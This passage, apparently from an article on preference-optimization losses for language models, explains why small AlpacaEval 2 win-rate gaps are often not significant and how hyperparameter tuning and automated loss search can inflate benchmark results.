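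This is persuasive when the measurements are good, but they often aren't good enough to choose between losses. If two models each win about a quarter of AlpacaEval 2's 805 comparisons, their win rates must differ by about 4 percentage points for the gap to be significant, by a calculation that ignores the fact that both models answer the same questions. Many published gaps are smaller. Gupta and colleagues also note that researchers tune SimPO's learning rate, β and γ to raise scores on benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2, so the winning score partly reflects this tuning.

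Automated search makes this problem worse, because it compares many more candidates. *EvoRank* (2026) used a language model to evolve losses for decision trees that rank search results, and the discovered losses didn't transfer. The possible improvement was smaller than the noise in any evaluation fast enough to run during the search. Decision trees are very different from language models, and DiscoPOP's loss did work on new tasks. But a developer who picks a loss by its score alone should test it again on data and judges that weren't used to choose it.
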